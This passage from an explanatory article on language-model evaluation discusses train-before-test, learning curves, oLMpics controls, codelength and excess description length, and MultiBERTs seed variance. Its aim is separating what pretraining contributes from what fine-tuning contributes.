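Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other teams had trained further to reason about mathematics. In published results, these versions scored 27 points higher than the base model on average. Test-time alignment of all the models nearly eliminated the gap. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose developers trained it on the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead, so the procedure doesn't make every model score the same.

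A Llama model with 3 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on MATH500. The base model's score rose from 0.6% to 40.5%, while the reasoning version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%. The gap between them shrank from 49 points to 6.

A score of 0.6% clearly understated what the Llama base model could do. But the experiment doesn't show that familiarity with the format explains the whole improvement. Majority voting also trains a model to settle on the answer it already gives most often, which can raise accuracy even when the model understands the format perfectly. After alignment, the base model has also had reinforcement learning on mathematics, like some of the versions it is compared with. The result shows that the base model could catch up with very little labelled data.

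The sizes of the gaps are also uncertain, because the scores before alignment come from other teams' papers and may have been measured under different test settings. Such a difference could be why the Llama reasoning version appeared to get worse.

The Qwen result is also harder to interpret because *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) presents evidence that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included widely used mathematics benchmarks, among them MATH-500. If so, alignment may have worked partly by helping the base model recall solutions from that data. The Llama result makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

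Fine-tuning every model also makes evaluation slower. For a small Qwen model on GSM8K, supervised train-before-test took 32 times as long as direct evaluation, while test-time alignment and testing took 6.6 times as long. Test-time alignment relies on majority voting, though, so it doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct answers can look completely different.

### Potential is different from present knowledge

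In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang compares direct evaluation to an exam for which only some students happen to have covered the material. Train-before-test gives every model the same preparation. Zhang recommends direct evaluation to find out which model works best immediately, and train-before-test to find out which adapts best to new data.

A preparatory course also changes what an exam measures. Two students who get the same mark after the course may have started with different amounts of knowledge, and the one who knew less may have learned faster. Similarly, train-before-test measures knowledge in the learning sense, where a model knows something if it quickly learns tasks that depend on it. This is the right comparison for someone who plans to fine-tune a model, but it is less useful for finding out which facts or rules of grammar the model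 had learned before fine-tuning.

More pretraining can even make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared two versions of OLMo-1B after instruction tuning. The one pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change. Ranking the two versions by their scores after fine-tuning would therefore put the one with less pretraining first. That ranking would be useful to someone choosing a model to adapt, but it wouldn't show that the higher-ranked model had learned more from its pretraining text.

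## How can one evaluation separate pretraining's share from fine-tuning's?

A researcher can find out how much one factor, such as the pretrained weights or the labelled data, contributes to a GLUE score by changing only that factor.

Randomly initialised baselines change only the pretrained weights, and train-before-test gives every model the same task training. Tamkin and colleagues applied the random baseline to some of BERT's layers at a time, with 5,000 labelled examples. In one run, they randomised three neighbouring layers and fine-tuned the whole model. In a second run, they kept the pretrained weights in those three layers and randomised the other nine. The first run shows how much performance depends on what the three layers learned in pretraining, and the second shows how well the model performs when only those layers are pretrained. But neither run shows whether the weights already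 held an ability or only made it easy to learn.

Changing the amount of labelled data, with the pretrained weights fixed, gives some evidence of how much of a score comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Changing only the random seed shows how much of a difference in scores could be due to chance.

### Reading a learning curve

To plot a learning curve, a researcher might score the same pretrained model after training it on no examples, 100, 1,000 and the full set, restarting from the original weights each time. The scores at the small sizes depend mostly on pretraining, because a model can't learn much English from 100 labeled examples. The scores at larger sizes also reflect whatever the model learned from the labels.

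The curve can be compared with a second one for the same architecture starting from random weights. The vertical distance between them is the benefit of pretraining in points, and the horizontal distance is the number of labels it saves. Yogatama and colleagues trained a randomly initialised model much like BERT on all of MNLI for 500,000 steps, and it reached 66.3%. Mehrafarin and colleagues' pretrained BERT passed that score with 2,500 labels, so pretraining saved roughly 390,000 labels at that level. With the full training set, pretraining added about 17 points. Both figures are rough because the two teams trained their models differently.

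BERT's score with zero fine-tuning examples is useful only when the task can be phrased as filling in a missing word, because that format needs no new output head.

### oLMpics and its controls

Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) built such curves for eight reasoning tasks in *oLMpics*. In six, the model fills a gap from a short list of words, so it can answer before any further training. For example, it chooses "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence about a 21-year-old and a 35-year-old. For these six tasks, they froze the encoder and trained only the word-prediction layers, usually on 62 to about 4,000 examples. The other two tasks have longer answers and need a new head, so they fine-tuned the whole network and had no score from before fine-tuning.

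*Life after BERT* (2022), which used the oLMpics tasks, explains that they come with training sets because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned on a task can fail it solely because of the wording.

A rising curve could still come from the labels, so Talmor and colleagues added controls. Their baseline for the six tasks feeds simple pretrained word vectors into a small network instead of using a pretrained encoder. Another control removed almost all the language. The age question became two numbers with a gap between them, and the possible answers became "blah" and "ya". If a model learns this version as well as the original, its pretrained knowledge of language probably doesn't explain its score on the original.

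The table shows accuracies for two tasks. BERT-WWM is a version of BERT pretrained to fill in whole words instead of pieces of words. The last column gives the average number of points a model lost without language, with small training sets weighted more heavily.

| Task | Model | No training | Best on the curve | Loss without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing ages | RoBERTa-large | 98 | 100 | 51 |
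| Comparing ages | BERT-WWM | 70 | 100 | 15 |
| Comparing ages | Baseline | 49 | 79 | 0 |
| "Always" or "never" | RoBERTa-large | 14 | 55 | 5 |
| "Always" or "never" | BERT-WWM | 10 | 57 | 3 |
| "Always" or "never" | Baseline | 20 | 56 | 2 |

In the second task, the model completes statements such as "rhinoceros ___ have fur" with one of five words from "never" to "always". BERT-WWM's accuracy rose from 10% to 57% with at most 1,000 training examples, well above the 35.5% for always giving the most common answer. But the baseline reached 56%, and removing the language lowered BERT-WWM's score by only three points. Talmor and colleagues concluded that the models learned the task mostly from the labels. Without these controls, the improvement could have been taken as evidence that BERT already knew much of what the task tests and only had to learn how to express it.

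That conclusion is about the pretrained encoder, because the baseline also had pretrained word vectors. The encoder stayed frozen, so full fine-tuning might have made better use of it.

On the age task, both pretrained models reached 100%, so their final scores alone would not distinguish them. RoBERTa-large could do the task almost perfectly before fine-tuning and fell to chance without the language. BERT-WWM still learned a lot from the numbers alone, so the labels probably taught it part of the task.

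Even RoBERTa-large's 98% shows only a narrow ability. When the sentence gave birth years instead of ages, accuracy fell to 76%. When the birth-year sentence used typical ages as the years, accuracy fell to 12%. In that case, the model seems to have ignored the wording and treated the person with the smaller number as younger.

### Scoring how quickly a model learns

Many learning curves are easier to compare when each is reduced to a single number. Talmor and colleagues averaged the accuracies on each curve, giving the most weight to those from small training sets. Yogatama and colleagues proposed online codelength, which is low for a model that learns quickly. On MNLI, it was 89 kilobits for BERT and 132 for ELMo.

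The blocks in that experiment were too large for studying pretraining. Each MNLI block had 40,000 examples, and the first one added the same fixed amount to every model's codelength. Since BERT gets near its final accuracy within a single block, its codelength did not reflect most of the learning it was meant to measure. Sinha and colleagues' blocks, which started at 64 examples, are a better choice.

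Codelength also charges a model for labels that nobody could predict, such as those on which annotators disagree. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract that cost:

EDL = codelength − n × L

Here n is the number of training labels and L is the average number of bits the finished model needs to encode a new label. EDL measures how much useful information the model absorbed from the labels. The numbers below are invented and assume 1,000 yes-or-no labels.

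| Invented case | Codelength | L | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1,000 bits | 1.0 | 0 bits |
| Ability largely present before training | 230 bits | 0.2 | 30 bits |
| Ability largely new | 500 bits | 0.2 | 300 bits |

After training, the last two models predict new labels equally well, but one absorbed ten times as much from the training data. Donoway and colleagues argue that accuracy and loss curves don't cleanly distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one, because both can produce the same score before training.

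EDL alone doesn't separate pretraining's share from fine-tuning's. Learning the answer format also takes bits early in training, so a new head would raise a model's EDL even if the model learned nothing else. EDL also depends on the training algorithm. The paper supports the measure with proofs and toy models, not with GLUE scores.

### Do more labels hide pretraining differences?

If fine-tuning on a lot of data overwrites pretraining, models with different pretraining should become more alike as the training set grows. Roque and Velasco tested this on the models they had pretrained on ordinary and simplified web text. For each task, they counted the examples in the rarest class. They then built a small training set with half that number from every class and a tiny set with a quarter. For RTE, this gave 1,240 and 620 examples, compared with 2,490 in the full set. They fine-tuned each model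 three times on the same subsets.

The table compares two of the 256-million-parameter models. One was pretrained on the original text twice, and the other was pretrained on it once, mixed with a simplified copy. The figures are the second model's lead in points.

| Task | Full | Small | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| MNLI | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| QQP | +0.7 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
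| MRPC (F1) | +2.2 | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| RTE | +5.8 | +7.9 | +5.6 |
| Average | +1.8 | +1.9 | +1.9 |

The average lead is almost the same in every column, so more labels barely reduced it. Most of the lead comes from RTE, where scores varied by about two or three points between fine-tuning runs. On MNLI and QQP, the lead grows slightly as the training set shrinks, as one would expect if labels gradually replaced pretraining, but the change is too small to be sure of.

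MRPC adds almost no evidence. With the full set, the first model's F1 was 81.9, but labeling every pair a paraphrase scores about 81. The smaller sets, unlike the full one, were also balanced between the two labels, so the label mix changed along with the amount of data.

The range of sizes, from about 600 to 10,000 examples, is too narrow to answer the question in general. The experiment did not test 100 examples, where pretraining should matter most, or hundreds of thousands, where it should matter least.

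### Luck in pretraining and luck in fine-tuning

Roque and Velasco's results include only one pretraining run per version, so the lead could come from luck rather than from the simplified text. Measuring that luck requires repeating the pretraining.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT-base 25 times, changing only the initial weights and the order of the training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per GLUE task. The table shows how often two fine-tuned models gave different answers to the same example. All pairs had different fine-tuning seeds, so the first column of figures reflects fine-tuning alone.

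| Test | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | First as a share of second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 25.7% | 27.0% | 95% |
| MRPC | 8.3% | 9.6% | 86% |
| QQP | 5.0% | 5.9% | 85% |
| CoLA | 8.5% | 10.3% | 83% |
| MNLI | 6.4% | 9.9% | 65% |
| HANS, non-entailment | 11.7% | 18.1% | 65% |

On RTE, two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights disagree on a quarter of the examples, and changing the pretraining run adds very little disagreement, so a single RTE result is mostly a poor guide to which pretraining run was better. On MNLI and HANS, about a third of the disagreement appears only when the pretraining run changes. Accuracy on HANS varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed. McCoy and colleagues couldn't have seen this variation in the hundred models they fine-tuned, because all of them started from the same weights.

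Random variation in pretraining can matter more when the encoder is frozen. Sellam and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen MultiBERTs to decide which person a pronoun refers to, then measured the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias and employment statistics. They averaged the correlations within each pretraining run, and these averages had a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.11. When they instead averaged random groups of five results, ignoring which run each came from, the standard deviation was only 0.05. Most of the variation between the runs' averages therefore came from pretraining.

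They also tested whether pretraining for two million steps was better than for one million, using five pretraining seeds. MNLI accuracy rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, a clear improvement. RTE accuracy rose by more, from 64.4% to 65.5%, but that gain could easily have been chance. They judged each gain by repeatedly resampling both the pretraining seeds and the test examples and checking how often it disappeared. Resampling only one of the two can make a result look more certain than it is.

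Fine-tuning runs can score differently because the models differ in quality or because of the particular examples in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that the standard deviation of error rates between runs on the MRPC test set was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. It estimates that with unlimited test examples, these would be 0.21 and 2.08. The BERT-large runs therefore did differ in quality. The BERT-base runs were almost equally good, and most of their apparent differences came from which test examples were used. The 15% of BERT-base runs that scored best on the validation set beat the average test accuracy by only 0.09 points.

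Fine-tuning for longer may help on tasks with small datasets. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) reports that accuracy on RTE's development set varied considerably during fine-tuning but didn't fall even when the training loss was close to zero.

The number of seeds a comparison needs depends on the claim. To choose between two released models, it is enough to repeat the fine-tuning, because the pretrained weights can be treated as given. A claim that one pretraining method is better than another also requires repeating the pretraining, which takes much more compute. Each MultiBERTs run took about 1,728 hours of chip time on Google's TPUs.

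### An invented example: two models that tie

Suppose models A and B have the same architecture but different pretraining text. A researcher fine-tunes both on an entailment task like MNLI, with ten seeds each, and gets the scores below. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | A | B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with all 100,000 task examples | 84.1 | 84.0 | 60 |
| Accuracy with 100 task examples | 58 | 44 | 35 |
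| Probe on the frozen model: which noun is the subject? | 81 | 93 | 74 |
| Swapped subject and object, after full fine-tuning | 12 | 41 | 2 |

Going by the first row, the choice between A and B hardly matters for someone with 100,000 labels and new examples much like the old ones. Pretraining helped both, since random weights reach only 60%. But the close scores don't show that A and B learned the same things in pretraining, because scores on a task like this are to some extent bound to be close. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, all hundred models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 MNLI development examples and wrong on another 526, so only 28% of the examples could separate any of them.

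With 100 examples, A is clearly the better starting point for this task. It may have learned more about meaning in pretraining, or it may just learn a shortcut, such as word overlap, faster. The last row makes the shortcut explanation more plausible, because A nearly always fails when the two sentences contain the same words in a different order.

Random weights already give the probe 74% on finding subjects, so the fair comparison is the gain over that baseline, which is 7 points for A and 19 for B. This shows that subjects are easier to identify from B's vectors, but not that B uses this information to judge entailment.

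B's better result on swapped sentences is consistent with B using the information about subjects. To test that directly, the researcher could remove this information from B's vectors, as in amnesic probing, and see whether B's lead disappears. The table doesn't show what either model can do without training. And with only one pretraining run per model, the results can't show that B's kind of text generally produces models like B.

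Models' rankings can change on data they weren't trained on. When Yogatama and colleagues trained BERT and ELMo on SQuAD, BERT scored about five points higher on that dataset. On questions from another dataset about relations between people and things, ELMo scored higher, with 60.2 to BERT's 55.3.

### Matching the test to the claim

Each of the three claims people most often base on a benchmark score needs a different test, and the baseline matters as much as the test.

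| Claim about a model | Test | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| It encodes syntax | A probe on the frozen model, scored by accuracy and codelength | The same probe on an encoder with random weights, and on word vectors alone |
| It is the better starting point | Learning curves on the intended task, with equal tuning and several fine-tuning seeds | The rival model, and random weights with training settings that suit them |
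| It can do the task now | An untrained test with several wordings | Guessing, or the best of several random guessers if the researcher picks the best wording |
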